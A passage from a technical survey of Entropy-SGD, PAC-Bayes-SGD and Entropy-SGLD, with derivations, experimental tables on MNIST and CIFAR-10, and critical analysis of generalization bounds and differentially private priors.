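$$\min_{w'}\left[\hat R(w') + \frac\gamma2\|w'-w\|^2\right],$$

which has the same lowest points as the original loss. Smoothing may still help the weights get there, but it no longer changes which valley is best.

Minibatch noise raises the real temperature of SGLD above the nominal one. With an inner step size of 0.1 and thermal noise of 0.0001, it is larger than the injected noise once the error in the gradient has a standard deviation above about 0.0003. The preference for width may therefore be stronger than the calculation suggests, but it is hard to say by how much, because minibatch noise has a different size in each direction and changes as $w'$ moves.

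In the same valley, averaging the loss over Gaussian perturbations of standard deviation $\sigma$ leaves the curvature at $a$ but raises the floor by $\sigma^2 a/2$, so the penalty grows in proportion to the curvature rather than to its logarithm. Bruno and colleagues use this effect in an algorithm that runs ordinary SGLD but computes each gradient at randomly perturbed weights. They tie the size of the perturbation to the temperature by $\sigma = \beta^{-(1+\kappa)/4}$, with $\kappa = 0.1$ in their experiments. At $\beta = 200$ million, $\sigma \approx 0.005$, and the penalties for curvatures 100 and 1 differ by 0.0013 per direction, over 100,000 times the difference under local entropy. A separate source of noise can therefore preserve the preference for flat regions at low temperature.

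### The smoothness and stability argument

Chaudhari and colleagues also gave a theoretical reason to expect better generalization. Local entropy is a smoother objective than the original loss, and gradient descent on a smoother objective depends less on any single training example.

For the first step, let $H$ be the smoothness constant of the loss, which limits how fast its gradient can change. The Entropy-SGD paper treats the loss as quadratic near $w$ and approximates the gradient of the smoothed loss by $(I + \nabla^2\hat R/\gamma)^{-1}\nabla\hat R$. As in the quadratic example, the gradient shrinks by the factor $1/(1+a/\gamma)$ in a direction of curvature $a$. To get one factor that works everywhere, the paper assumes that no eigenvalue of the Hessian lies between $-2\gamma - c$ and $c$, for some small $c > 0$. Then the smoothness constant falls to $H' = H/(1+c/\gamma)$, and the largest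 slope $K$ falls by the same factor.

The second step uses a 2015 theorem by Hardt, Recht and Singer about uniform stability, which is the most that the loss on any example can change when one training example is replaced. Stability limits the expected generalization gap. For $T$ steps of SGD with a suitably decreasing learning rate, the theorem gives, up to constants,

$$\text{stability} \lesssim \frac1n\,K^{1/(1+H)}\,T^{\,1-1/(1+H)}.$$

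A smaller $H$ gives a smaller limit. Chaudhari and colleagues conclude that whenever $T > K$, Entropy-SGD has a lower limit than SGD, equal to the SGD limit multiplied by $(K/T)^{H-H'}$.

The Entropy-SGD paper calls its assumption about the eigenvalues "admittedly unrealistic". The assumption rules out eigenvalues near zero, but about 94% of the eigenvalues measured in the paper are near zero. The paper says the conclusion should still hold qualitatively without the assumption, but doesn't prove it.

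The size of the claimed gain is also doubtful. Substituting the new constants into the theorem gives the exponent $(H-H')/[(1+H)(1+H')]$ instead of $H - H'$. The two are close only when $H$ is small. For $H = 40$, about the largest curvature in the small MNIST network, with $c/\gamma = 0.01$ and $T/K = 10{,}000$, the printed formula makes the upper bound on the error 38 times smaller, while direct substitution makes it about 0.2% smaller. In either case, the argument compares only upper bounds, so it does not prove that Entropy-SGD's actual error is lower. *A Survey of Optimization Methods for Training DL Models* (2025) nevertheless repeats the theorem as showing that Entropy-SGD generalizes better than SGD.

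Dziugaite and Roy objected instead that the analysis uses the definition with $\beta = 1$, while the algorithm runs with thermal noise of 0.001 or less. They calculate that this difference makes the Lipschitz constant of the objective about $10^6$ to $10^8$ times larger, so that the claim of a smoother objective no longer holds.

Part of that factor is a matter of scale. $F_\gamma$ is $-\beta$ times the smoothed loss, and dividing by $\beta$ only changes the step size. What remains of the objection becomes clear from the second derivative of the smoothed loss,

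$$\nabla^2 \hat R_\gamma(w) = \gamma I - \beta\gamma^2\,\mathrm{Cov}(w'),$$

where $\mathrm{Cov}(w')$ is the covariance matrix of the local Gibbs distribution. Since a covariance is never negative, the upward curvature cannot exceed $\gamma$ at any temperature. *Deep Relaxation* proves a similar limit that does not involve $\beta$. The downward curvature has no such limit. Suppose $w$ lies midway between two equally good narrow valleys 0.1 apart, with $\gamma = 0.03$ and $\beta = 200$ million. The variance of $w'$ along the line between them is then about 0.0025, and the second derivative is about −450. A tiny move to either side sends nearly all the mass into one valley and reverses the gradient. The smoothed loss is gentle inside the valleys but has sharp ridges between them, and the stability theorem requires smoothness in both places. The objection therefore stands, although the valley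 floors themselves are as smooth as the original analysis suggests.

### The original experiments

Chaudhari and colleagues compared Entropy-SGD with well-tuned SGD or Adam, a variant of SGD that adapts the step size for each weight. Because every outer step uses $L$ minibatches, they multiplied the number of passes through the data by $L$ to get "effective epochs", which are roughly proportional to computing time. They measured performance on images by the percentage of wrong labels and on text by perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per word or character. A perplexity of 78 corresponds to the uncertainty of choosing among 78 equally likely words.

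| Network and data | Entropy-SGD | Effective epochs | SGD or Adam | Epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST | 1.37 ± 0.03% | 120 | 1.39 ± 0.03% | 66 |
| LeNet, MNIST | 0.50 ± 0.01% | 80 | 0.51 ± 0.01% | 100 |
| All-CNN, CIFAR-10 | 7.81 ± 0.09% | 160 | 7.71 ± 0.19% | 180 |
| LSTM, Penn Treebank (words) | 77.66 ± 0.17 | 25 | 78.6 ± 0.26 | 55 |
| LSTM, *War and Peace* (characters) | 1.217 ± 0.005 | 25 | 1.226 ± 0.01 | 40 |

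On images, the errors differ by no more than the variation between runs. Entropy-SGD needed slightly less computation for the two convolutional networks but nearly twice as much for the fully connected one. On text, it was clearly faster. On Penn Treebank, a collection of about a million words, it reached a slightly lower test perplexity with less than half the computation.

The columns differ in dropout and momentum as well as in method. On MNIST, the baseline used dropout of 0.5, which switched off half the units at random during training, while Entropy-SGD used 0.15 or 0.25. On Penn Treebank, Entropy-SGD used momentum and the baseline did not, because SGD trained badly with it there. The paper describes tuning the momentum as crucial for the text results. Some of the gain in speed may therefore come from the momentum, which the averaged gradient made usable, and not from wider valleys.

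The two loops improve on plain SGLD. SGLD run directly on the loss reached 0.63% error with LeNet after 300 epochs and 9.89% on CIFAR-10 after 500, while Entropy-SGD reached lower error in both cases with far less computation. Entropy-SGD also ended with a lower training loss than SGD in every experiment, so finding wider valleys did not require accepting a higher loss. The Entropy-SGD paper suggests that the wide valleys are also deeper.

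Follow-up work by some of the same researchers casts doubt on the role of the injected noise. In *Deep Relaxation* they reran the CIFAR-10 comparison and obtained errors of 7.96% with Entropy-SGD and 7.94% with SGD. A version with only 5 inner steps and no injected noise or averaging reached 7.89%. Averaging the gradient over Gaussian perturbations did worse, at 9.04%. Chaudhari, Baldassi and colleagues (2017) also left out the injected noise in *Parle*, a method for training several copies of a network in parallel, and relied on minibatch noise. Pittorino and colleagues later reported lower errors than SGD on several image tasks with a revised schedule for the scope, but they too kept the thermal noise at 0.0001.

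SGD may have tied with Entropy-SGD on images because it already tends towards wide low-loss regions. *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (2026) presents SGD as biased towards regions of high local entropy, because minibatch noise is stronger in steep directions and tends to push the weights out of narrow valleys. The 2016 experiments cannot settle this, since they compare errors and running times but not the curvature at the points where Entropy-SGD and SGD stopped.

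## PAC-Bayes-SGD: training the bound itself

PAC-Bayes-SGD directly minimizes an upper bound on error. It returns a distribution over weights and a bound on the error of the stochastic network that samples its weights from that distribution. Dziugaite and Roy introduced the method in 2017 to test the hypothesis that ordinary SGD finds good solutions only where they are surrounded by a relatively large volume of nearly equally good ones. If so, one should be able to replace the trained weights with a broad distribution around them without losing much accuracy, and a broad distribution can stay close to a broad prior.

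### Two forerunners

*Keeping Neural Networks Simple by Minimizing the Description Length of the Weights* (Hinton and van Camp, 1993) trained a network with independent Gaussian noise on every weight, learning a mean and a variance for each. The training objective was the expected squared error plus the KL divergence between the distribution of the noisy weights and a prior. This sum comes from coding theory. It measures the length of the message needed to transmit the weights and the remaining errors, and imprecise weights take fewer nats to send.

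Hinton and van Camp's network had 4 hidden units and 521 weights, and was trained on 105 examples to predict the effectiveness of peptide molecules. Its squared error on new molecules was 0.286 times that of always guessing the mean. This relative error was 0.967 for the same network without noise or penalty, and 0.317 with carefully tuned weight decay. They computed no bound, and their prior would not have allowed one because it was a mixture of five Gaussians that they fitted to the weights during training, without accounting for this fitting in their objective. They also found that the objective was lowest for a useless network that ignored its inputs, so they phased in the penalty on the weights to avoid it.

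Langford and Caruana computed PAC-Bayes bounds for neural networks in *(Not) Bounding the True Error* (2002). They trained a network in the usual way, then searched, one weight at a time, for the amount of noise that raised the training error by a fixed target of 1% or 5%. Adding noise to all the weights at once raised the error further, so they scaled the noise down until the whole network met the same target. With only 100 or 200 training examples, the bounds were nonvacuous, and two to three orders of magnitude below the best bounds for deterministic networks.

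Those networks had two hidden units. In a network with hundreds of thousands of weights, changing one weight usually has no visible effect on the training error, so the search doesn't reveal which weights matter. Dziugaite and Roy replaced the search with gradient descent on the bound, which adjusts all the noise levels together.

### The objective

The posterior is a Gaussian with mean $w$ and a separate variance $s_i$ for each weight. The prior is a Gaussian with mean $w_0$, the random initialization, and the same variance $\lambda$ for every weight. PAC-Bayes-SGD minimizes

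$$\tilde R(Q) + \sqrt{\tfrac12 B}, \qquad B = \frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P) + 2\ln\!\big(b\ln\frac{c}{\lambda}\big) + \ln\frac{\pi^2 n}{6\delta}}{n-1},$$

over $w$, $s$ and $\lambda$. Here $\tilde R(Q)$ is the average logistic loss of the stochastic network on the training set, and $b = 100$, $c = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0.025$ are constants. The KL divergence has the closed form

$$\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P) = \frac12\left[\frac{\sum_i s_i + \|w-w_0\|^2}{\lambda} - d + d\ln\lambda - \sum_i \ln s_i\right].$$

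This is the square-root bound from the first section with the logistic loss in place of the error rate. Independent weights keep the problem small because a distribution over 471,000 of them has only 471,000 variances, whereas a full covariance matrix would have about 111 billion distinct entries.

Dziugaite and Roy also tried an objective that was linear in the KL divergence and got similar results, probably because the square root is nearly linear over the relevant range. At the final KL divergence of their 600-unit network, the square root has the same slope as a linear bound with $\beta \approx 48{,}000$, which is close to the $n - 1 = 54{,}999$ of the linear version.

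### The procedure

1. Draw the initial weights $w_0$ at random, with a standard deviation of 0.04 before truncation at two standard deviations, and keep a copy.
2. Train from $w_0$ by SGD with momentum for 20 passes through the data, until the training error is close to zero.
3. Centre the posterior on the trained weights. Set each variance $s_i$ to $|w_i|$ and the prior variance $\lambda$ to $e^{-6} \approx 0.0025$.
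4. Draw a vector $\xi$ of $d$ standard normal numbers, perturb the weights to $w' = w + \xi\odot\sqrt s$ (where $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry), and compute the gradient of the objective with the loss evaluated at $w'$.
5. Update $w$, $\tfrac12\ln s$ and $\tfrac12\ln\lambda$. The logarithms keep the variances positive.
6. Repeat steps 4 and 5 for 200,000 iterations, then compute the certificate.

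Step 3 of the printed pseudocode assigns $|w_i|$ to $\tfrac12\ln s_i$ instead of to $s_i$. Implementing it as printed would start every variance at 1 or more.

Dziugaite and Roy used no minibatches after step 2, so each of the 200,000 iterations is a full pass through the data. This is ten thousand times as many passes as SGD needed to train the network.

Step 4 uses the reparametrization trick. The average loss over $Q$ has no closed-form expression, and its gradient must account for how $s$ affects which weights are drawn. Writing the draw as $w' = w + \xi\odot\sqrt s$ solves this, because the distribution of $\xi$ is fixed. If $g$ is the gradient of the loss at $w'$, the gradient estimates are $g_i$ for $w_i$ and $g_i\,\xi_i\sqrt{s_i}$ for $\tfrac12\ln s_i$. Both equal the gradient of the average loss in expectation, so one draw per step is enough.

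The second gradient looks like pure noise, but its average measures curvature. In a valley with loss $\frac a2 w_i^2$, $g_i = a(w_i + \xi_i\sqrt{s_i})$, so the average of $g_i\,\xi_i\sqrt{s_i}$ is $a s_i$. The loss therefore pushes the variance down, more strongly in steeper directions, while the KL divergence pulls it towards $\lambda$. For the linear objective $\hat R(Q) + \mathrm{KL}/\beta$, the two forces balance at

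$$\frac1{s_i} = \frac1\lambda + \beta a.$$

In a flat direction, the posterior keeps the prior's variance and adds nothing to the KL divergence. With $\lambda = e^{-6}$ and $\beta = 55{,}000$, the standard deviation in a direction of curvature 1 shrinks from 0.05 to 0.004, which adds about 2 nats. A KL divergence of 5,144 nats therefore allows at most about 2,600 such directions out of 471,000.

### Centring the prior on the initialization

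Langford and Caruana centred their prior at zero. In a large network, this can make the KL divergence between posterior and prior very large even before training. The initial weights $w_0$ of the 600-unit network have a squared length of about 583, so with $\lambda = e^{-6}$, a posterior still centred at $w_0$ would have a KL divergence of about 118,000 nats from a zero-centred prior. With 55,000 examples, that is enough to make the bound vacuous.

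With the prior centered at $w_0$, the bound penalizes the weights only for their distance from $w_0$. This prior is valid because $w_0$ is drawn at random, without access to the training data.

Dziugaite and Roy themselves justify the centre $w_0$ by symmetry. Reordering a network's hidden units gives a different weight vector that computes the same function. Random initialization fixes one ordering, and SGD is unlikely to change it, so the trained weights should lie closer to $w_0$ than to a centre that favors no ordering.

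### Paying for the prior variance

The prior variance $\lambda$ is a different matter, since the optimizer tunes it on the training data and the theorem forbids a data-dependent prior. Dziugaite and Roy solved this with a union bound, as Langford and Caruana had done. They fixed in advance an infinite list of allowed values,

$$\lambda_j = c\,e^{-j/b}, \qquad j = 1, 2, 3, \dots,$$

and gave the $j$th value a share $6\delta/(\pi^2 j^2)$ of the failure probability $\delta$. These shares add up to $\delta$, because $\sum_j 1/j^2 = \pi^2/6$. All the bounds therefore hold together with probability at least $1-\delta$, and the user may pick whichever value gives the best one. During optimization $\lambda$ varies continuously. Afterwards, the user rounds it to one of the two neighbouring grid values.

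The price is small. At $\lambda = e^{-6}$, $j$ is about 370, and the smaller share of $\delta$ adds about 12 nats. A badly chosen $\lambda$ would be much worse. With the posterior fixed, the KL divergence is smallest at some $\lambda^*$, and any other value increases it by

$$\frac d2\left[\frac{\lambda^*}{\lambda} - 1 + \ln\frac{\lambda}{\lambda^*}\right].$$

For 471,000 weights, a $\lambda$ that is 10% too large adds about 1,040 nats. Neighbouring grid values differ by only 1%, so rounding $\lambda$ to the grid adds at most about 3 nats.

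### Computing one certificate

Optimization used the logistic loss, but the certificate requires the stochastic network's error rate on the training set, which is an average over infinitely many networks. Dziugaite and Roy estimated this average by drawing 150,000 weight vectors from the final posterior and testing each on all 55,000 training images, for a total of over 8 billion predictions. An estimate that was too low would invalidate the bound.

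They therefore replaced it with an upper limit that holds with probability $1-\delta'$ over the draws, where $\delta' = 0.01$. This limit is again the binary-KL inverse, now with $\ln(2/\delta')/150{,}000 \approx 0.000035$ on the right-hand side. The replacement raises a training error of about 0.027 by 0.0014 and the final certificate by less than 0.003. The two failure probabilities add up, so the certificate holds with probability $1 - 0.025 - 0.01 = 0.965$ over the choice of the training set and the draws.

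The first section calculated a certificate for the 600-unit network from Maurer's theorem, using its corrected training error of 0.028 and its KL divergence of 5,144 nats. Dziugaite and Roy's own calculation also includes the cost of choosing $\lambda$. With $\lambda$ near its starting value, that term is $2\ln 370 \approx 11.8$, and the remaining confidence term is $\ln(\pi^2 \cdot 55{,}000/0.15) \approx 15.1$. A different final $\lambda$ would hardly matter, because it enters through a double logarithm. Therefore

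$$B = \frac{5144 + 11.8 + 15.1}{54{,}999} \approx 0.0940.$$

The certificate is again 0.161, because

$$0.028\ln\frac{0.028}{0.161} + 0.972\ln\frac{0.972}{0.839} \approx -0.0490 + 0.1430 = 0.0940,$$

which equals $B$. The square-root form would give about 0.245.

The KL divergence accounts for almost all of the gap between 0.028 and 0.161. If it were zero and the other terms stayed the same, the bound would be about 0.033.

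### Results on two-class MNIST

Dziugaite and Roy turned the MNIST digits into a two-class problem, 0 to 4 against 5 to 9, and applied the method to six fully connected networks. They also trained one of the architectures on random labels.

| Hidden layers | Weights | Test error after SGD | Stochastic training error | Stochastic test error | KL (nats) | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 471,000 | 0.018 | 0.028 | 0.034 | 5,144 | 0.161 |
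| 1200 | 943,000 | 0.018 | 0.027 | 0.035 | 5,977 | 0.179 |
| 300, 300 | 326,000 | 0.015 | 0.027 | 0.034 | 5,791 | 0.170 |
| 600, 600 | 832,000 | 0.016 | 0.028 | 0.033 | 6,534 | 0.186 |
| 1200, 1200 | 2,384,000 | 0.015 | 0.029 | 0.035 | 8,558 | 0.223 |
| 600, 600, 600 | 1,193,000 | 0.013 | 0.027 | 0.032 | 7,861 | 0.201 |
| 600, random labels | 472,000 | 0.508 | 0.112 | 0.503 | 201,131 | 1.352 |

All six bounds on true labels are well below 0.5, the error rate of random guessing, although every network has more weights than there are images. The bounds also grow slowly with network size. The largest network has seven times as many weights as the smallest, but its bound is 0.223, compared with 0.170 for the smallest. A bound based on the norms of the weights did much worse, becoming vacuous for a 600-unit network within a fraction of SGD's first pass over the data.

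Still, the bounds are about five to six times the stochastic test error, and held-out images would give a limit of about 0.03. The bounds also rank the networks poorly. The three-layer network has the lowest test error, both with and without added noise, but the second-highest bound.

The bound applies to the stochastic network, whose test error is about twice that of the network SGD found. Dziugaite and Roy checked whether the two networks are close. The SGD weights were nearer to the posterior mean, measured in posterior standard deviations, than any of 10,000 random draws from the posterior. This is a weak test, because in 471,000 dimensions nearly every draw lies about 686 standard deviations from the mean. It shows that the root-mean-square change per weight during optimization was less than one standard deviation.

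On random labels the method correctly fails to certify anything. Its value of 1.352 is the square-root term alone, without the training error. The exact inversion would give about 0.99, which is just as useless. The method would have obtained a much better bound, about 0.516, by returning the prior unchanged, with an error of 0.5 and a KL divergence of zero. The optimizer started from weights that had memorized the labels and, even after 500,000 iterations, had not moved far enough from those weights, so the value of 1.352 is partly due to a failure of optimization. Wu, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Dissecting Hessian*, reran the experiment with a few changed settings and got 0.605, while their bounds on true labels stayed within 0.007 of the originals.

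### Why the bound is loose

*Dissecting Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds based on the Mean-Field Approximation* (Pitas, 2019) examined the components of the 2017 result separately. "Mean-field" is a physics term for treating the weights as independent. Pitas trained networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10 with ten, five and two classes, and kept the posterior centred on the trained weights throughout.

In the simplest version, the posterior and the prior have the same variance $\lambda$ in every direction, so the KL divergence is $\|w - w_0\|^2/(2\lambda)$. On MNIST, moving the prior's centre from zero to the initialization was enough to make vacuous bounds nonvacuous. Learning a separate variance for each weight barely improved the bound further. On CIFAR-10, every bound was vacuous, whatever the prior or posterior.

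If so, the distance from initialization accounts for most of the KL divergence, and the 471,000 learned variances contribute little. This conclusion is uncertain because Pitas did not let the means move and because his gradient training of the variances had probably not converged. Dziugaite and Roy found that moving the means was necessary for bounds as tight as theirs. When Pitas set the variances by the balance formula above, with an estimate of each weight's curvature, the MNIST bounds improved by 5 to 10%.

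To test how much a better prior could help, he then chose the prior variance of each weight from the training data. The result shows what independent weights could achieve with ideal prior variances, but it is not a valid bound. The numbers improved by only another 5 to 10% and remained far from tight.

Pitas concluded that the independence of the weights was the main limit. A small example shows how much independence can matter. Suppose 100 weights affect the loss only through their sum, so that $\hat R = \frac a2(\sum_i w_i)^2$, and that $\beta a\lambda = 1000$. With independent noise, every weight has to be precise, because an error in any one of them changes the sum. The smallest achievable value of $\beta\hat R(Q) + \mathrm{KL}$ is then $50\ln 1001 \approx 345$ nats. Correlated noise can lower this to $\frac12\ln 100{,}001 \approx 5.8$ nats, because the individual weights can be imprecise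 as long as their errors cancel.

Real networks have some of this structure. Hidden units with the usual ReLU activation, $\max(0, x)$, never output negative values, so the inputs to the next layer have a large common average. Wu and colleagues found that the steepest directions of a layer's loss mostly change a neuron's incoming weights in proportion to this average input. To a first approximation, then, a neuron's incoming weights affect the loss through one weighted sum.

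They used this to rotate the posterior, making its noise independent along the estimated eigenvectors of each layer's Hessian instead of along the individual weights. The prior has the same variance in all directions, so the rotation doesn't affect it, and the theorem allows the posterior to depend on the data in any way. They otherwise followed the 2017 procedure, and also tried two networks on the ordinary ten-class problem.

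| Network | Bound with independent weights | Bound with rotated noise |
|---|---|---|
| 600 | 0.154 | 0.120 |
| 1200 | 0.175 | 0.142 |
| 300, 300 | 0.169 | 0.125 |
| 600, 600 | 0.192 | 0.146 |
| 600, random labels | 0.605 | 0.568 |
| 600, ten classes | 0.287 | 0.213 |
| 200, 200, ten classes | 0.417 | 0.215 |

These figures are for the version that updates the eigenvectors as the means move. With the eigenvectors fixed at the SGD solution, the bound for the 600-unit network fell only to 0.146. Pitas had also tried a simpler form of correlated noise that linked only the weights entering the same neuron. For moderate to low training errors, this noise beat even his invalid best case for independent weights by 4 to 8%.

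Independence therefore accounts for roughly a fifth to a quarter of the two-class bounds, but most of the gap remains unexplained. More flexible noise also makes the bound more complicated to calculate. In *Stochastic Neural Network with Kronecker Flow*, Huang, Touati and colleagues (2019) passed Gaussian noise through learned nonlinear transformations. This can represent more complicated dependence, but the KL divergence then has no closed form, so they had to estimate it by sampling and add another confidence term for that estimate.

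Symmetry also makes the bound looser. The theorem would still hold with the KL divergence between distributions over functions, which is never larger than the one between distributions over weights. A layer of 600 units can be ordered in $600!$ ways that all compute the same function. Dziugaite and Roy prove that for a prior that treats all orderings alike, such as one centred at zero, averaging the posterior over them reduces the KL divergence by at most $\ln(600!) \approx 3{,}242$ nats. Nobody can compute the KL divergence of a mixture this large, which is another reason they centred the prior on the initialization instead.

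ReLU networks have a second symmetry that is easier to exploit. Multiplying all the weights into a hidden unit by a positive number and dividing the weights out of it by the same number leaves the network's function unchanged. For instance, a unit with incoming weight 10 and outgoing weight 0.1 computes the same function as one with both weights equal to 1, but its squared distance from zero is 100.01 instead of 2. Rescaling a posterior this way gives another posterior with the same error rate. Since the theorem covers all posteriors at once, searching for the best rescaling requires no extra confidence term.

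*Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds* (Rouchouse, Gonon and colleagues, 2025) gave an algorithm that provably finds the best rescaling when the prior is a Gaussian centred at zero. On MNIST networks with 25,000 to 1.5 million weights and a CIFAR-10 network with 5.2 million, it typically reduced the KL divergence about fourfold and halved the bound. Some vacuous bounds became nonvacuous. It may not halve PAC-Bayes-SGD's bound of 0.161, because a prior centred on the initialization already removes much of the distance that rescaling would save.

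Even with these corrections, the prior contains no information about the task, so everything the network learns has to appear as movement away from random weights. The most direct remedy is to learn the prior's centre from a separate part of the data.

### How the objective differs from Entropy-SGD's

Both methods favor broad regions of low loss, but they express the preference differently. Roy and Džiugaitė (2017), in *Deep Neural Networks*, a set of lecture slides, write the PAC-Bayes-SGD objective in its linear form, which makes the comparison easier. Leaving out the confidence terms and writing $\hat R$ for the training loss, PAC-Bayes-SGD minimizes

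$$\mathbb{E}_{w'\sim\mathcal N(w,\,\mathrm{diag}(s))}\big[\hat R(w')\big] + \frac1\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\mathcal N(w,\mathrm{diag}(s))\,\|\,\mathcal N(w_0,\lambda I)\big)$$

with $\beta = n$, and Entropy-SGD minimizes

$$-\frac1\beta\ln \mathbb{E}_{w'\sim\mathcal N(w,\,I/(\beta\gamma))}\big[e^{-\beta\hat R(w')}\big].$$

PAC-Bayes-SGD averages the loss itself and adds a separate term, the KL divergence, that depends on the posterior's width and position. Without this term, the objective would not favor a wide posterior, and the variances would shrink towards zero around a minimum. Entropy-SGD needs no separate term because the logarithm of the average exponential already depends on how much low-loss volume lies near $w$.

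The difference matters when good and bad weights are mixed, as in the previous section's example, where half of the weight vectors near $w$ had loss 0 and half had loss 1. Sampling from the whole neighbourhood gives an expected loss of 0.5, so PAC-Bayes-SGD has to shift or narrow its Gaussian to reduce the loss. The local Gibbs distribution puts almost all its probability on the good half, which adds a KL divergence of $\ln 2$ nats, or 0.007 after division by $\beta = 100$.

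The Gibbs posterior minimizes the linear bound, so no Gaussian posterior can achieve a lower value for the same prior and $\beta$. The advantage of a Gaussian is that we can sample it exactly and compute its KL divergence, and the certificate requires both.

The two methods also differ in the role of $w$, which is the centre of the posterior in PAC-Bayes-SGD and the centre of the prior in Entropy-SGD. The PAC-Bayes-SGD bound includes a penalty for moving $w$ away from $w_0$. Entropy-SGD moves the prior during training with no penalty in its objective, so the minimized value does not give a valid PAC-Bayes bound.

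## Entropy-SGLD: making the bound behind Entropy-SGD valid

The objective of Entropy-SGD has the form of a PAC-Bayes bound, but its prior depends on the training data. Dziugaite and Roy proved this connection in 2018 and modified the algorithm so that a bound could hold. The modified version, Entropy-SGLD, has a bound of about 3% on two-class MNIST, compared with 16% for PAC-Bayes-SGD, but the 3% depends on an assumption about convergence that nobody can check.

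### The bound inside local entropy

Up to a constant, the smoothed loss $-F_\gamma(w)/\beta$ is the minimum that the Gibbs posterior attains when the prior is $P_w = \mathcal N(w, I/(\beta\gamma))$, a Gaussian centred on the current weights:

$$\min_Q\left[\hat R(Q) + \frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P_w)}{\beta}\right] = -\frac1\beta F_\gamma(w) - \frac{d}{2\beta}\ln\frac{\beta\gamma}{2\pi}.$$

The last term does not depend on $w$, so maximizing local entropy over $w$ minimizes the linear PAC-Bayes bound jointly over the posterior and the centre of the prior. The minimizing posterior is the local Gibbs distribution, which the inner loop of Entropy-SGD is meant to sample from. The bound would apply to a stochastic network that draws its weights from this distribution, but Entropy-SGD returns only $w$, the centre of the prior.

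Dziugaite and Roy use the multiplicative linear bound, which requires $\beta < 2n/L_{\max}$ for a loss with range $L_{\max}$. With 60,000 images and a range of 4, $\beta$ must be below 30,000, so the thermal noise $\sqrt{2/\beta}$ must be above 0.008. Chaudhari and colleagues used noise of 0.001 or less, so their $\beta$ was at least 2 million. The additive linear bound allows any $\beta$, but at 2 million its last term alone is about 67. Neither linear bound would be useful at the original settings, even with a legitimate prior.

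However, the prior is not legitimate, and Entropy-SGD can overfit as a result. Dziugaite and Roy trained a convolutional network with 126,711 weights on two-class MNIST with random labels, where the true error rate is always 50%. Entropy-SGD overfitted whenever the thermal noise was 0.005 or less, a range that includes all the original settings. Available implementations quickly reached zero training error, and so did the stochastic network that samples from the local Gibbs distribution.

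### Differential privacy

The PAC-Bayes theorem allows the prior to depend on the data distribution. For example, a Gaussian centred on weights that suit handwritten digits in general would be a valid prior, but the training set is the only available information about them. The solution is to learn the prior from the training set while limiting how much any single example can affect it.

Differential privacy makes this precise. It comes from the problem of releasing results computed from personal records without revealing anything about any one person. Let $\mathcal A$ be a randomized algorithm, and let $S$ and $S'$ be any two training sets that differ in one example. The algorithm is ε-differentially private if, for every set $B$ of possible outputs,

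$$\Pr[\mathcal A(S)\in B] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[\mathcal A(S')\in B].$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is the privacy parameter, not the thermal noise. The probability is over the algorithm's randomness, and the inequality must hold for every pair of neighbouring training sets, however unlikely. At $\varepsilon = 0.0327$, if the output lands in some region with probability 10%, replacing one example can change that probability only to between 9.7% and 10.3%. A deterministic algorithm can meet the definition only by ignoring the data, so a learning algorithm needs noise. A weaker version, approximate differential privacy, also allows a small additive error on the right-hand side.

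Anything computed from a private output without further use of the data is equally private, so if $w$ is private, the Gaussian prior centred on it is too. The posterior doesn't have to be private, because the PAC-Bayes theorem allows it to depend on the data in any way.

The standard way to choose weights privately is the exponential mechanism, which samples them from a density proportional to $e^{\beta\cdot\text{score}}$. If replacing one example changes the score of any weight vector by at most $\Delta$, then the exponential and the normalizing constant each change by a factor of at most $e^{\beta\Delta}$, so the sample is $2\beta\Delta$-differentially private. Sampling from a Gibbs posterior is the exponential mechanism with the negative empirical risk as the score. Replacing one example changes the empirical risk by at most $L_{\max}/n$, so the sample is $\varepsilon$-differentially private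 with $\varepsilon = 2\beta L_{\max}/n$.

### What a private prior costs

Dziugaite and Roy (2018), in *Data-dependent PAC-Bayes priors via differential privacy*, turned this into a PAC-Bayes bound. Call a training set bad for a prior if some posterior violates the ordinary bound. When the prior is independent of the data, a bad combination has probability at most $\delta'$. When the prior comes from the same data, its probability can be higher, but privacy limits the increase. Earlier work by Cynthia Dwork and colleagues had shown that for an ε-differentially private algorithm and any $b > 0$, the probability is at most $e^k\delta' + b$, where

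$$k = \frac{\varepsilon^2 n}{2} + \varepsilon\sqrt{\frac{n\ln(2/b)}{2}}.$$

If all $n$ examples pushed the prior in the same direction, $k$ could be as large as $\varepsilon n$. For independent examples, their effects mostly cancel, so the main term is much smaller when $\varepsilon$ is small.

To keep the total failure probability at $\delta$, one shrinks $\delta'$ by the factor $e^k$, which adds $k$ nats to the bound. With $b = \delta/2$, the result is that with probability at least $1-\delta$, for all $Q$,

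$$\mathrm{kl}\big(\hat R(Q)\,\|\,R(Q)\big) \le \frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P(S)) + \ln(4\sqrt n/\delta)}{n} + \frac{\varepsilon^2}{2} + \varepsilon\sqrt{\frac{\ln(4/\delta)}{2n}},$$

where $P(S)$ is the private prior. A smaller $\varepsilon$ reduces the last two terms but leaves the prior less well matched to the data, which increases the KL divergence. The best $\varepsilon$ is usually far below 1. If it shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$, the privacy cost falls as $1/n$, the same rate at which the bound divides the KL divergence.

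The Entropy-SGLD experiments used an earlier version of this theorem, in which privacy adds $2\max\{\ln(3/\delta), n\varepsilon^2\}$ nats. When $n\varepsilon^2$ is larger, this adds $2\varepsilon^2$ to the right-hand side, roughly four times the main term above.

### The repaired algorithm

Entropy-SGLD applies the exponential mechanism to local entropy. It aims to sample $w$ from a density proportional to $e^{\beta_{\text{out}}F_\gamma(w)}$, where $\beta_{\text{out}}$ is a second, outer inverse temperature. The inner loop works as in Entropy-SGD, with 20 SGLD steps at thermal noise $\sqrt{2/\beta}$, and yields the running average $\mu$. The outer step then moves the weights towards this average and adds fresh noise:

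$$w \leftarrow w + \tfrac12\eta\beta\gamma\,(\mu - w) + \sqrt{\eta/\beta_{\text{out}}}\;\xi.$$

This noise is the only new operation, but Dziugaite and Roy also changed the inner temperature and the loss. They set $\beta = \sqrt n \approx 245$ on MNIST, which makes the thermal noise about 0.09, at least 90 times the original value. They capped the loss because an unbounded loss would allow one example to have an unlimited effect. They did this by squeezing every predicted probability into the range from $e^{-4}\approx 0.018$ to 0.982, which keeps the cross-entropy below 4.

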